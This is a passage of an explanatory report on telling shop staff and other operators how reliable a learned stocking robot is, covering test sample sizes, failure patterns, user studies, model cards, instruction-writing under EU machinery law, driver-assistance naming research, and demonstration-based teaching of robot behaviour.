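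Even a robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 attempts could have a true success rate as low as 83.2%, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robots. Testing for rare but dangerous failures takes far more attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the robot drops fewer than one bottle in a hundred, a tester would need 299 attempts without a drop, because a robot that dropped exactly one in a hundred would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. It also takes about 356 attempts with each policy to tell one that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time, according to *Physical AI*. A technician who thinks the robot has got slightly worse since last month probably can't confirm it by watching for an evening.

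Published research mostly falls well short of these numbers. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, examined 13 recent papers on robot foundation models and found that they typically made 10 to 20 attempts per condition. None gave confidence intervals. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes the same habit in research on robot hands. Only 70 of the 113 robot-hand papers surveyed in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) state how many real attempts their main result is based on. One exception is *LEAF* (2026), which uses 120 task instances per model to test AI agents that control robots, and gives Wilson intervals. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 attempts per task for conclusions about single tasks. It made only ten per task, which leaves a margin of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%, so it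 reports combined scores.

Researchers are looking for ways to learn more from fewer attempts. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a method that gives credit for partial success and checks the evidence as it comes in, so that a comparison can stop as soon as the answer is clear. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real attempts with many simulated ones. These methods help a developer choose between policies or estimate average performance. But the clerk wants to know about jars, and the robot may do badly with jars even if its average over all products is good.

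#### What the interval leaves out

A Wilson interval accounts only for chance, and it assumes that the attempts are independent. Twenty attempts on one afternoon, with one tester and one arrangement of the shelf, may all be easier for the same reason. The interval also doesn't account for new conditions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues repeated part of the shirt-folding test from the same starting arrangements after their lab was reorganised. A policy that had succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts failed all 8. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, since the interval for 13 in 20 runs from 43% to 82%, and the interval for 0 in 8 stops at 32%. The researchers noticed the drop only because they had recorded the starting arrangements and could recreate them. A supermarket that moves its shelving could check for a similar drop by repeating a short list of standard attempts.

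The figures also apply only to the trained copy of the policy that was tested. The Toyota team notes that its uncertainty ranges do not account for randomness in training, which led to large differences among Cowling's four copies. If a manufacturer retrains the robot but keeps the old success rates in its documents, those rates describe a policy the robot no longer uses.

### What the failures look like

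Two policies with nearly the same success rate can fail in different ways, so the person nearby has to watch for different things. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a two-armed robot put an energy bar on a tray. One policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and the other in 14 of 20, too close to say which was better. Six of the first policy's seven failures were failed grasps or early drops. The second policy picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. If the bar were a glass jar, a clerk would need to watch the gripper with the first policy and where the jar was being taken with the second.

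Recording each step also shows how far the robot gets before it fails. A policy for serving pancakes succeeded in 4 of 23 attempts, although it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. It failed when it tried to lift the pancake onto the plate. A person who knew this could let the robot flip the pancakes and then serve them themselves.

A robot can fail by not moving at all. In one of the Toyota team's simulated tasks, turning a cup upside down, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts under normal conditions. This did not happen when the team changed the conditions, so an operator could not have guessed it from the usual rule that unfamiliar conditions are harder.

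Completion times help a supervisor tell a slow attempt from a stuck one. Arkhangelskiy recorded the time to each success for four models on a real arm that moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between bins. He separated failures that more time would not fix, such as an object lost outside the workspace, from attempts that were still under way when time ran out. The best model took about seven times as long per object as a person steering the same arm by remote control. A manufacturer that published such times could tell the supervisor how long to wait before stepping in. If nearly all successful placements began within 20 seconds, an arm that had been still for a minute would probably never start.

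### What people do with the information

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues studied how non-roboticists use success rates and failure cases (*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, 2026). They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or consistently failed checks on whether they had read the information. The other 101 judged 16 household tasks, such as closing an oven door or moving a can of soup to the refrigerator. The tasks came from published evaluations of three learned models on real robot arms.

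Participants received up to four kinds of information about a task: an estimate of the robot's success rate, an estimate of its most likely failure, its actual success rate on a similar task, and an actual failure on that task. Each person saw all 16 combinations, from none to all four, each with a different task. They rated their confidence that the robot would succeed, then watched a video of it succeeding or failing, with the outcome drawn at random according to the robot's actual success rate on the task.

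| Information | Found it useful | Made people more comfortable with the robot | Improved predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate | 79% | Yes, when high | Yes |
| Estimated failure | 63% | No | No |
| Success rate on a similar task | 84% | Yes, when high | No |
| Failure on a similar task | 71% | No | No |

All four kinds also made participants feel better informed, and the success rates did so more than the failures. Only the estimated success rate made their predictions significantly more accurate, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time.

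Participants with the most useful information did slightly worse than they would have done by always predicting success. That would have been right about 66% of the time, the average success rate across the 16 tasks. Predicting success whenever the stated rate was above half, and failure otherwise, would have been right about 76% of the time, which is the best anyone could expect because the outcomes were random draws. The paper does not give the participants' accuracy without the estimate, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

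Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring. Sheidlower and colleagues inferred people's predictions from confidence ratings instead of asking for them directly. They counted a person as predicting success if the person agreed or strongly agreed that they felt confident the robot would succeed, and as predicting failure otherwise. Someone who saw "7/10 times" and sensibly answered "neutral" therefore counted as predicting failure. The study clearly shows that higher success rates made people more confident, but it is weak evidence about how well they can predict a robot, which a direct question about the outcome would have tested better.

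The "estimates" were also more accurate than a real robot could provide. Sheidlower and colleagues had no estimator, so they presented the measured rates and failures as the robot's forecasts. In practice, a robot facing a new task would have to estimate its chance of success without having tried the task, and could be badly wrong.

Even accurate rates may leave people too confident. When participants were most confident of success, the stated rate averaged only about 76%, or about one failure in four attempts. One participant treated anything below 70% as "iffy". But 11 of the 16 rates were based on five attempts each, and seven of those 11 were four successes out of five, which is consistent with a true rate as low as 38% or as high as 96%.

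Failure cases did not improve the predictions, but this is a poor reason to leave them out, because the study scored only whether people foresaw success or failure. A failure case mainly helps a person foresee how the robot will fail and prepare for it. In their written answers, 23 participants asked about failure rates and the damage failures might do, and seven asked how bad a failure could get. Sheidlower and colleagues recommend that developers report both the most common failures and the worst ones. For the stocking robot, these might be a skipped shelf and a dropped bottle, and a clerk who had read only about skipped shelves would not know to stand clear of falling bottles.

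The researchers also ran a short study with 14 people in the lobby of a university building, where a real arm repeatedly tried to put soup cans on a shelf. The arm used a policy trained only for that task, not a robot foundation model. Most participants again found all four kinds of information useful, with no significant differences between them. With the robot in front of them, they raised more practical questions, such as how much space it needed and whether a dropped can would crack a tiled floor. The group was too small to show more than that, and the researchers didn't test the participants' predictions.

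### Which tested task does a new request resemble?

No manufacturer can test every request that people might make of a robot foundation model. If a clerk asks for a product that is not in the test results, the clerk would naturally look up the most similar product that is. Participants in Sheidlower and colleagues' study liked results from similar tasks best, although 19 of them said the value of this information depended on how similar the tasks were.

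Their materials show how unreliable it can be to predict a robot's success at one task from its success at a similar one. The researchers tried to match tasks by comparing the wording of their descriptions and by asking language models, but the most consistent method was to have three people judge which skills each task required. Those people paired the soup can with a bottle of tea, since both go into the refrigerator. The robot had put away the soup in 4 of 5 attempts and the tea in 1 of 5. Across all 16 tasks, predictions based on the most similar task were off by 30 percentage points on average, while the average of the other 15 tasks would have been off by 20.

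Chance accounts for some of this. Two sets of five attempts at the same task, with a true success rate of 80%, would differ by about 19 percentage points on average. Some pairs, such as wiping a board and pushing down a toaster lever, also came from different models on different robots. Still, the matching was careful compared with what a clerk could do at two in the morning, and it was a worse guide than no matching.

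Tasks that sound alike can differ in how hard they are for the robot. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, Google DeepMind's charts show a humanoid unscrewing a light bulb with 92% accuracy and screwing one in with 36%, using the same hands. With another type of hand, it picked things up from a shelf with 76.3% accuracy and from the floor with 45.7%. Operators can't predict such gaps by comparing the robot with a human worker.

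The kind of difference from the training data seems to matter more than the amount. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports average progress scores of 0.83 on familiar tasks, 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 with new instructions, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 when the task needed new movements. Operators might therefore first ask whether a request needs a movement the robot has never made. A tin with a new label would probably be easier than a familiar tin that has to go in sideways. But these scores are for one model, and a change in what the robot sees can be just as damaging, as it was for the simulated policies that failed when their cameras moved by five centimetres.

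A more systematic approach is to learn from test results which tasks are related. Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, built a statistical model of performance across many tasks and policies, using the wording of the task descriptions to make a first guess at these relationships. They then used the model to choose the trials that would be most informative. In experiments on existing data from real and simulated robots, this reduced the effort needed for testing. The method was designed for researchers with a fixed list of tasks, and its forecasts for requests outside that list would need further testing. Developers are also working on robots that can judge whether a task is possible. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announces a benchmark for this ability,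 which the robot uses only once it is at work.

Until one of these methods is shown to work, the safest answer to a request for an untested task is that nobody knows whether the robot can do it. A manufacturer can still offer results from the most similar tested task, provided it names that task and says how it differs from the one requested, so that the clerk can see that the similarity is somebody's judgement.

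### What model cards for robots contain

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, training, test results and limits. Many manufacturers will build on another company's robot foundation model, so the model's card may be the first description of the policy they receive. The cards published so far contain little that a manufacturer could pass on to operators.

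Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) is among the more informative model cards. It reports that success rates rose with the amount of training data, to 53.3% on one type of robot and 75.6% on another, but omits the number of attempts and the results for each task. It covers known limitations in one sentence, which mentions tasks unlike the training data and robots with many joints. The company tracked collision rates, but the card does not give them. The card does state plainly that testing concentrated on standing two-armed robots and that the risks of mobile platforms are out of scope, which is probably the most useful information in it for the maker of a one-armed robot on wheels. The card for a companion model that plans tasks, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (2026), refers readers to the card of a general-purpose AI model for its limitations.

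The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes cards for its GR00T robot models. NVIDIA's *Explainability*, part of the card for GR00T N1.6, warns of weaker performance when furniture, objects or lighting vary, which is true of nearly every learned policy. It lists success rate as a performance measure but gives no figure. It also states that the model has not been tested for uses that require functional safety, which a manufacturer needs to know. A later card, NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026), covers a model whose only task is moving apples with a humanoid. It reports 402 training demonstrations and mentions an evaluation on a physical robot, but gives no success rate, number of attempts or failure case. A developer could have reported all three in one line for a model with a single task.

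Narrow models sometimes come with clear limits. NVIDIA's card for an ultrasound robot model states that the model will work well only in the one environment it was trained in, and should not be expected to work with other robots, probes or practice bodies. *GR00T N1.7*, a card for an adapted version of NVIDIA's model, lists three families of trained tasks (handling blocks, packing boxes and plugging in cables) and rules out use on other robots without further training. An operator could act on either statement, but such statements are easier to write for a narrow model than for one marketed as able to attempt almost anything.

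Even a better card would not describe the finished stocking robot, because the manufacturer would train the model further on its own demonstrations and mount it on its own arm. In its apple card, NVIDIA calls for additional testing with data from the intended use. For the invented robot, this means testing it again at the shelves with a box of jars, for more than five attempts.

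## Writing the instructions that operators read before use

Suppose the manufacturer of the invented stocking robot repeats the jar test with 100 attempts instead of five. The clerk will probably learn the result from the instructions for use, if she learns it at all. European law prescribes much of the instructions' content, but the manufacturer still decides whom to write for, what to put first and how to word it.

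### Who reads the instructions, and how much

At least four kinds of people read the invented robot's instructions: the clerk, the cleaner, the technician and the supervisor. If they all shared a single manual, the cleaner would have to find one sentence about the camera among pages on replacing the gripper. A separate sheet for each job, backed by a full manual, avoids this.

The Machinery Regulation divides users into only two groups, professionals, who operate a machine in the course of their work, and non-professionals. If non-professionals may operate a machine, the wording of its instructions must allow for "the level of general education and acumen" that the manufacturer can reasonably expect of them. Heuer-James and Schmeling (2023), in *New Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a white paper for the technical writers' association tekom Europe, point out that professional users may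 be almost unskilled. The law relies on their employers to make up for their lack of skill. The night clerk counts as a professional user even if she has never worked near a robot. The manufacturer would do better to write for her as it would for someone who had bought the robot for their home.

Most people read only part of a manual. In a US poll from August 2026, 14% of people said they read all of the manual for a new appliance or device, 29% most of it, 43% some of it and 8% none, while 6% were unsure. 98FM KCQ's *Who actually reads the instruction manual*, a radio station's article, reports these figures without a sample size. YouGov (2026) probably conducted the poll, as it published the same question that month. Age made little difference, as 16% of baby boomers and 12% of Generation Z said they read everything. BBC's *Could reading instruction manuals become a thing of the past* cites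 higher figures for people who read nothing, with one in five in a UK survey and as many as half in a US report.

People who read part of a manual matter more to its writer than people who read none of it, because the writer can still influence what they see. If the poll is right, a manufacturer can expect only about one reader in seven to reach a warning on the last page.

People also use manuals to look things up. Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2026) questioned 2,082 US adults in May, of whom about 1,840 drove a personal vehicle at least once a month. Only 8% of these drivers had never used their vehicle's manual. But when they last had a question about the vehicle, 30% went to the manual first, 22% tried a search engine or AI chatbot, 16% watched videos and 12% asked family or friends. Among those who had used the manual, 24% had trouble finding what they wanted or never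 found it. Of those who did find it, 15% had trouble understanding it. A writer with limited time might therefore improve the headings and index before simplifying the sentences.

All these figures are self-reported and concern household products and cars. An employer can also set aside paid time for reading, so a clerk may read more than someone who has just bought a toaster.

### What comes first

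Many readers will stop early, so the first page should contain the information that prevents the most harm. For the clerk, this is probably how to tell whether the robot is active, how to stop it, which failures could hurt her, and which products it must not handle. The company's history and the parts list can come later.

It can be hard to tell whether a machine is active. Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2025), in *I don’t know if I use it*, analysed a survey of 838 drivers to find what predicted that answer to a question about driver assistance. Novakazi (2025) describes a related problem, mode confusion, in which drivers are wrong about which level of automation is on. A hypothetical robot arm at rest may be switched off, waiting for an order or about to swing into the aisle. The clerk needs to know which light or message distinguishes these states before she reaches past the arm.

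A short text can affect how well operators understand and use a system. In AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Drivers’ Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, 78 experienced drivers used a simulator with adaptive cruise control, a programmed system that holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. A modest amount of information about the system's function and limitations produced large differences between groups in their mental models and subsequent performance.

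A sales department may object that a first page about dropped jars will put customers off. The best evidence on this question also comes from research on cruise control.

### What happens to a limitation after people have read about it

Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, tested how a first description of the system affects what drivers believe later. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, covers the experiment in more detail. The researchers selected 51 people from 396 applicants, according to the summary *Effects of preliminary information about adaptive cruise control*, and divided them into three matched groups of 17. Each group read a different description, about a page long, of the same system:

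- a correct description, including the problems that drivers would meet
- an idealised description that left the problems out
- an incorrect description that added problems which never occurred

Everyone then drove the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. A questionnaire tracked their mental models and their trust in the system. While driving, they worked on a visual side task. Beggiato and Krems reasoned that drivers who expected trouble would do less of the side task, so its pace would indicate how alert they were.

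The correctly informed drivers eased off the side task when a situation arose that the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after the system had failed them once. With experience over the three drives, the other groups' mental models moved towards that of the correctly informed group, but drivers with the idealised description had to meet each problem unprepared.

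Trust followed a different course. It rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers, even though the system failed as often for them as for the others. It started lower among drivers who had read about non-existent problems, but also rose. Among those given the idealised description, it started slightly higher, then fell from drive to drive and did not recover. A manufacturer that leaves the dropped jars out of its instructions may gain some goodwill on the first night and lose it over the following weeks.

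The third group also tended to forget problems it had read about but never encountered, and by the second drive these drivers were already less alert to them. This did no harm in the simulator, because the problems were fictitious and forgetting them made the drivers' mental models more accurate. Beggiato's follow-up study on real roads is more worrying. Fifteen drivers new to cruise control read the relevant parts of the owner's manual, which were correct, and drove the same route ten times in two months. Their learning, trust and acceptance levelled off fairly high after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel. But they tended to forget the limitations they had not encountered, even though these were real and could still surprise them.

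Both studies were small. A learned policy may also behave less consistently than cruise control, so its operators may need longer to correct a false belief. The pattern of forgetting probably still applies. The clerk will remember that jars fall, because it happens on most nights. The cleaner may knock the camera out of position once a year, long after she has forgotten why its position matters. Beggiato recommends periodically reminding users of limitations, for example on the car's display. The manufacturer of a stocking robot could also put a label on the camera mount, where the cleaner would see it each time she wiped the lens.

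Beggiato also concludes that more information is better in the long run. This is convincing for a one-page description that people read as part of an experiment, but it doesn't follow that a manufacturer should add 50 pages to a manual that most people read only in part.

#### Mistakes that experience does not correct

Some false beliefs persist after months of use. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,260 US owners of cars with partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. The owners had owned their cars for 13 to 21 months on average, depending on the brand, and over 70% of each brand's owners used the system every time or almost every time they drove. The survey excluded anyone who could not find basic information, such as the set speed, in a picture of the dashboard.

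The researchers showed the owners a video of a driver steering gently from one side of the lane to the other, and asked how their own car would respond. Ford and Nissan systems keep helping to steer. At the time, Tesla and General Motors (GM) systems stopped helping. Most owners of each brand believed their system kept helping, so most Tesla and GM owners were wrong.

Owners were also confused about whether they could take their hands off the wheel:

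| System | Designed for hands-free driving? | Owners with the wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | No | 45% thought they could let go for 30 seconds or longer |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | No | 38% thought the same |
| GM Super Cruise | Yes, on some roads | 59% thought it was not designed for extended hands-free use |
| Ford BlueCruise | Yes, on some roads | 46% thought the same |

The contrast with the simulator study probably depends on how visible a mistake is. A driver notices when cruise control fails to slow the car, but has more trouble telling whether the car is still helping to steer, because its corrections can be too small to see. The clerk in the invented store will soon learn that jars fall, but she may never learn that the robot puts new tins in front of old ones if the day staff rearrange them each morning without telling her. Instructions should include limitations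 that are hard to notice in use, even if they seem minor.

### How to word a limitation

People may understand a machine well in general and still be unsure of its limits. Salehi and colleagues (2025) interviewed drivers about Tesla's Autopilot and found that most had early mental models that matched the system, but there were gaps in their understanding of its limitations in city driving. The instruction "requires supervision" would not fill such a gap, because a driver could agree with it and still not know which streets are a problem.

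Here is a limitation of the stocking robot as a cautious legal department might write it:

> Performance may vary depending on product type and ambient conditions. Exercise caution with fragile items.

And here is a version for the clerk, with invented results from the longer jar test:

> In 100 tests with glass jars, the robot shelved 71, left 20 in the crate and dropped 9. A jar usually tilts in the gripper for a second or two before it falls. Stay two metres away while the arm is carrying glass, and do not try to catch a jar. We have not tested wine bottles, so do not ask the robot to shelve them.

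The clerk learns nothing about this robot from the first version, because it is true of almost any robot. She also has to decide for herself whether a yoghurt pot is fragile and what caution means. The second version includes the number of attempts along with the results, describes how the failure looks as it starts, and specifies a distance instead of advising "caution". It also distinguishes the failure that makes extra work from the one that could injure her, and a product that the robot handles badly from one that nobody has tested.

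The second version is more than four times as long. A manufacturer can't write this much about every limitation without burying the important ones, so it has to choose which ones to describe at length. The most common failure and the most harmful one are good candidates for the first page, and the rest can go in a table.

The writer should also describe conditions in terms the operator can observe. A limit stated as a distance from the training data would be useless to a clerk who has never seen that data. "Use only with the ceiling lights on" is less exact, but she can follow it. A line painted across the joint between the camera mount and the arm would let the cleaner check the camera's position without measuring anything.

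Some ordinary verbs cause trouble too. If the manufacturer writes that the robot "knows" the products or "gets confused" by glare, the clerk may compare the robot with a human shelf-stacker. The manufacturer could instead write "The robot often misses products under direct light", which describes the problem with glare without suggesting a human-like mind.

#### What to say about learning and updates

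An operator who reads only that the robot "uses AI" can't tell whether it will improve with practice, repeat yesterday's movements or change overnight. The instructions for the invented robot could settle these points in a few sentences:

> The robot learned its movements from recordings of people stocking shelves. It may move differently each time, even at the same shelf. It does not learn from anything you do in the store, so if you correct its arm, it may make the same mistake again. The test results in this booklet apply to software version 3.2. If the screen shows another version, ask your manager for the new results.

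A buyer should be able to find out from any robot's manual whether its behaviour was learned and whether it keeps learning after delivery. The manual should list what the manufacturer tested, so that anything missing from the list counts as untested. It should also give the software version tested, because retraining can change how the robot performs tasks that the developer never meant to affect.

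### What the operator should do at each failure

A table of failures works best if it starts from what the operator can see, since she usually doesn't know the cause. For the invented robot, the clerk's table might look like this:

| What you see | What it probably means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The arm has not moved for a minute, although the crate is full | It will not start by itself | Press "Pause", then "Restart", once. If it still does not move, call the supervisor. |
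| A jar tilts in the gripper | The jar is about to fall | Stay back. Press the stop button only if someone is within reach of the arm. |
| The arm is pushing against a shelf | It is stuck | Press the stop button. Do not pull the arm free. Call the technician. |
| The robot has passed over a shelf | The shelf is full, or the robot did not recognise the product | Check the shelf. If there is room, fill it by hand and note the product. |
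| The line on the camera mount is broken | The camera has moved | Do not start the robot. Call the technician. |

The clerk has much more time to respond to the problems in some rows than in others. She can look up what to do about a motionless arm, but a tilting jar will fall before she finds the page. The manufacturer therefore has to make sure she knows the advice about tilting jars, and about an arm pushing against a shelf, before her first night alone. The other three rows only need to be easy to find.

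The reader must also be able to follow the advice. "Contact the manufacturer" is little use at two in the morning if nobody answers the telephone until nine. If the manufacturer asks the clerk to judge whether a gripper is worn, it should tell her what a worn gripper looks like.

### Paper or screen

The Machinery Regulation allows digital instructions but still requires paper in some cases. Heuer-James and Schmeling welcome the digital option but think the remaining paper rules go too far. For example, they call the one-month deadline for a printed copy unrealistic, because the manufacturer of a custom machine may take many months to build it and can write the instructions only towards the end. They also ask whether a manufacturer may put the online instructions behind a password, which matters to a clerk in a hurry.

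Evidence on what users prefer is mixed. Heuer-James and Schmeling report that 62.7% of users don't want instructions on paper. But in Consumer Reports' survey, 71% of drivers had used the printed manual that came with their vehicle, while 17% had read the manual on a phone or tablet, 15% on a computer and 7% on the vehicle's touchscreen. The two results are compatible because people use the manual they are given, even if they would have preferred another format.

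For a robot with a learned policy, the strongest argument for putting the instructions on a screen is that the manufacturer can replace the text when it replaces the policy, whereas a booklet would still list the old success rates. The law may require such updates. It defines instructions for use as including information to ensure that a machine "remains fit for purpose during its entire lifetime", and a machine's lifetime includes digital modifications that the manufacturer foresees. Heuer-James and Schmeling take this to refer to repairs. It could arguably cover planned retraining too, although its drafters do not seem to have had that in mind.

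Paper is better when something has just gone wrong, because a clerk dealing with broken glass should not have to log in. The invented manufacturer could print the first page and the table of failures on a card fixed to the robot, with the software version in large type, and put everything else online. Search engines should be able to index the online part, because many people will start with a search. Otherwise, someone who asks a chatbot about a motionless arm may get advice for a different robot, or for a policy that the manufacturer has since replaced.

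### Names and advertisements that compete with the manual

The clerk may have seen the robot's name and a sales video before she opens the manual. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020) tested how a system's name and the emphasis of its training materials affect what drivers understand about it. The researchers gave 90 drivers who had never driven a partially automated car brief training on a real system, GM's Super Cruise, under one of two invented names. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed its capabilities and convenience. The other half learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed its limitations and the driver's responsibility. Neither version contained false information or left out anything important for safety.

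The AutonoDrive group was more likely to believe that the system would respond to a construction worker standing in the road, although all the materials stated that it would not. According to the motoring organisation AAA, 45% of this group thought the system would make them more comfortable using a handheld phone at the wheel, against 13% of the DriveAssist group. The figures for eating were 65% and 27%. On a 31-mile motorway drive, the AutonoDrive group kept their hands off the wheel for longer. They were also more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system switched itself off unexpectedly.

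This is strong evidence that the impression created by the rest of the text can outweigh a correct sentence in the instructions. It doesn't show how much of the effect came from the name, because the name and the emphasis changed together. Afterwards, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said that the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group.

Many of the differences persisted after the drive, and some grew. In the cruise control study, however, driving brought the groups' beliefs closer together, probably because the simulated route included situations that the system could not handle. Drivers cannot learn from a drive how a system responds to a construction worker in the road unless they encounter one.

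Surveys on names alone suggest a smaller effect. InsideEVs' *IIHS*, an article on an older survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that 6% of participants thought it safe to nap while using a system called Autopilot, compared with 3% for competing names. CollisionWeek's *AAA Research Shows 4 In 10 People Misjudge Driving Systems' Ability* (2018) reports that 40% of Americans expected a system to be able to drive the car by itself if it had a name like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist, two of which sound fairly modest.

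Comparing owners of different brands is less informative, because the owners differ too. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* suggests that the name ProPILOT Assist signals a helper and not a replacement for the driver. But it also notes that most Super Cruise owners in its survey were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. A careful name helps, but it cannot replace instructions. In the survey by Mueller and colleagues, 38% of Nissan owners overestimated how long they could let go of the wheel, despite the word "Assist". Most GM owners did not believe Super Cruise was designed for extended hands-free use, although it was heavily advertised as hands-free.

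#### Two decisions about Tesla

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law, according to the agency's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Tesla's website had also described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The judge wrote that the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

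The California DMV gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla stopped using the term in its California marketing. Tesla had already changed the other name at issue to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It has also sued to overturn the ruling, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

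A jury can hold a manufacturer partly responsible for a crash even when its instructions were correct. In 2019, a driver in Florida dropped his phone and bent down to look for it while his Tesla was on Autopilot. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Tesla's instructions told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, in a verdict of about $243 million. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the trial judge upheld the verdict and that Tesla was expected to appeal.

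The victims' lawyers criticised the name "Autopilot", but that was only one of their arguments, so the verdict does not show that the name alone made Tesla liable. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), they mainly argued that Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and had not done enough to keep drivers attentive. The jury seems to have accepted both arguments. European manufacturers should find this reasoning familiar, because the Machinery Regulation also puts design ahead of warnings. The maker of the stocking robot could program the order screen to reject wine bottles, which would work even for a clerk who had not read the manual.

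## Training operators to predict what the robot will do

A night clerk who has read that jars sometimes fall may still not know what the invented stocking robot will do when a crate blocks its usual aisle. She could watch it for a week, but most of what she saw would be routine. Researchers have looked for ways to choose a few examples that teach people the most about a robot's behaviour, and have tested these methods by asking people to predict what the robot will do next. Most of these experiments used simulated robots in small grid worlds, where a short list of rewards and penalties determines everything the robot does.

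### What a demonstration rules out

Suppose a simulated robot delivers packages across a grid, with a penalty for each step and an extra penalty for driving through mud. A person who sees the robot drive around a patch of mud can infer that crossing it would have carried a larger penalty than the detour. Researchers call this inference from behaviour to rewards and penalties inverse reinforcement learning. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) assume that people learn about robots in roughly this way and choose demonstrations accordingly.

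The robot always takes the path with the highest total reward. Each path that it could have taken but didn't therefore gives an inequality:

w · (μ_robot − μ_other) ≥ 0

- w is the list of reward weights, with one number for each feature that matters. Costs are negative.
- μ_robot is the list of how often each feature occurs on the robot's path.
- μ_other is the same list for the other path, from the same starting point.
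- The dot means that we multiply the matching entries of the two lists and add the results.

The full method can also count later events for less than earlier ones, but the example below leaves this out. The example has two features, patches of mud and steps. Each step lowers the reward by 1 and each patch of mud lowers it by an unknown amount m, so w is (−m, −1). Both paths deliver the package, so the reward for delivery cancels out.

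In one demonstration, the robot takes 6 clean steps instead of a 4-step path through one patch of mud. The lists are (0, 6) and (1, 4), and their difference is (−1, 2). The inequality becomes m − 2 ≥ 0, so the penalty for mud is at least 2. In another demonstration, the robot crosses one patch in 4 steps instead of taking 8 clean ones. The difference is (1, −4), which gives 4 − m ≥ 0, so the penalty is at most 4.

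A learner who has seen both demonstrations can predict much of the robot's behaviour, but not all of it. Suppose the robot treats each patch of mud as equivalent to 3 extra steps, and it must either cross three patches on the direct route or take a clean detour of 8 extra steps. It takes the detour, because the mud is equivalent to 9 extra steps. A learner who believes that each patch is equivalent to only 2.5 would expect the robot to drive through, because 7.5 is less than 8. Both demonstrations are consistent with that belief.

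Lee and colleagues use the range of weights that fit a demonstration for both teaching and testing. A narrower range makes a demonstration more informative. It also makes a test question harder, because the learner needs a more exact idea of the weights to predict the path.

Two online studies tested this with 162 people in total. Participants knew which features counted but not their weights, and coloured shapes replaced the mud and other objects so that nobody could guess the weights. After watching two to five demonstrations in each of three simple games, participants predicted the best path in new layouts. They got 89% of the easy tests right, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones, so the difficulty measure worked well.

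The measure of informativeness did not predict how well people did on the tests. People who saw the demonstrations that should have taught them most got 61% of the tests right, compared with 65% and 67% for people who saw less informative ones, though these differences could easily be due to chance. A perfect reasoner needs only two or three well-chosen examples, but people probably also need some that it would find redundant.

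People did about as well when the demonstrations went from easy to hard as when they went from hard to easy. On the hard tests, people who had seen only highly informative demonstrations did better (46%) than those who had worked up to them (34%). Keeping the pictures simple and changing as little as possible from one demonstration to the next helped more than ordering by difficulty. It raised scores on the hard tests from 31% to 45%, which gives some support to variation theory's advice to change one thing at a time.

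### Choosing the next demonstration from what the learner expects

A demonstration teaches little if the learner already expected it. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore had a computer choose each demonstration by estimating what the learner would wrongly predict. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Start with a rough model of the learner's beliefs, for example that steps cost something and that mud could cost any amount.
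2. Draw a sample of specific beliefs from this model, such as "mud costs 1" and "mud costs 10".
3. For every available demonstration, work out which path a learner with each of these beliefs would expect.
4. Compare the expected paths with the robot's actual path, and calculate which beliefs the comparison would rule out.
5. Show the demonstration that rules out the most, update the model, and repeat until no demonstration would add anything.

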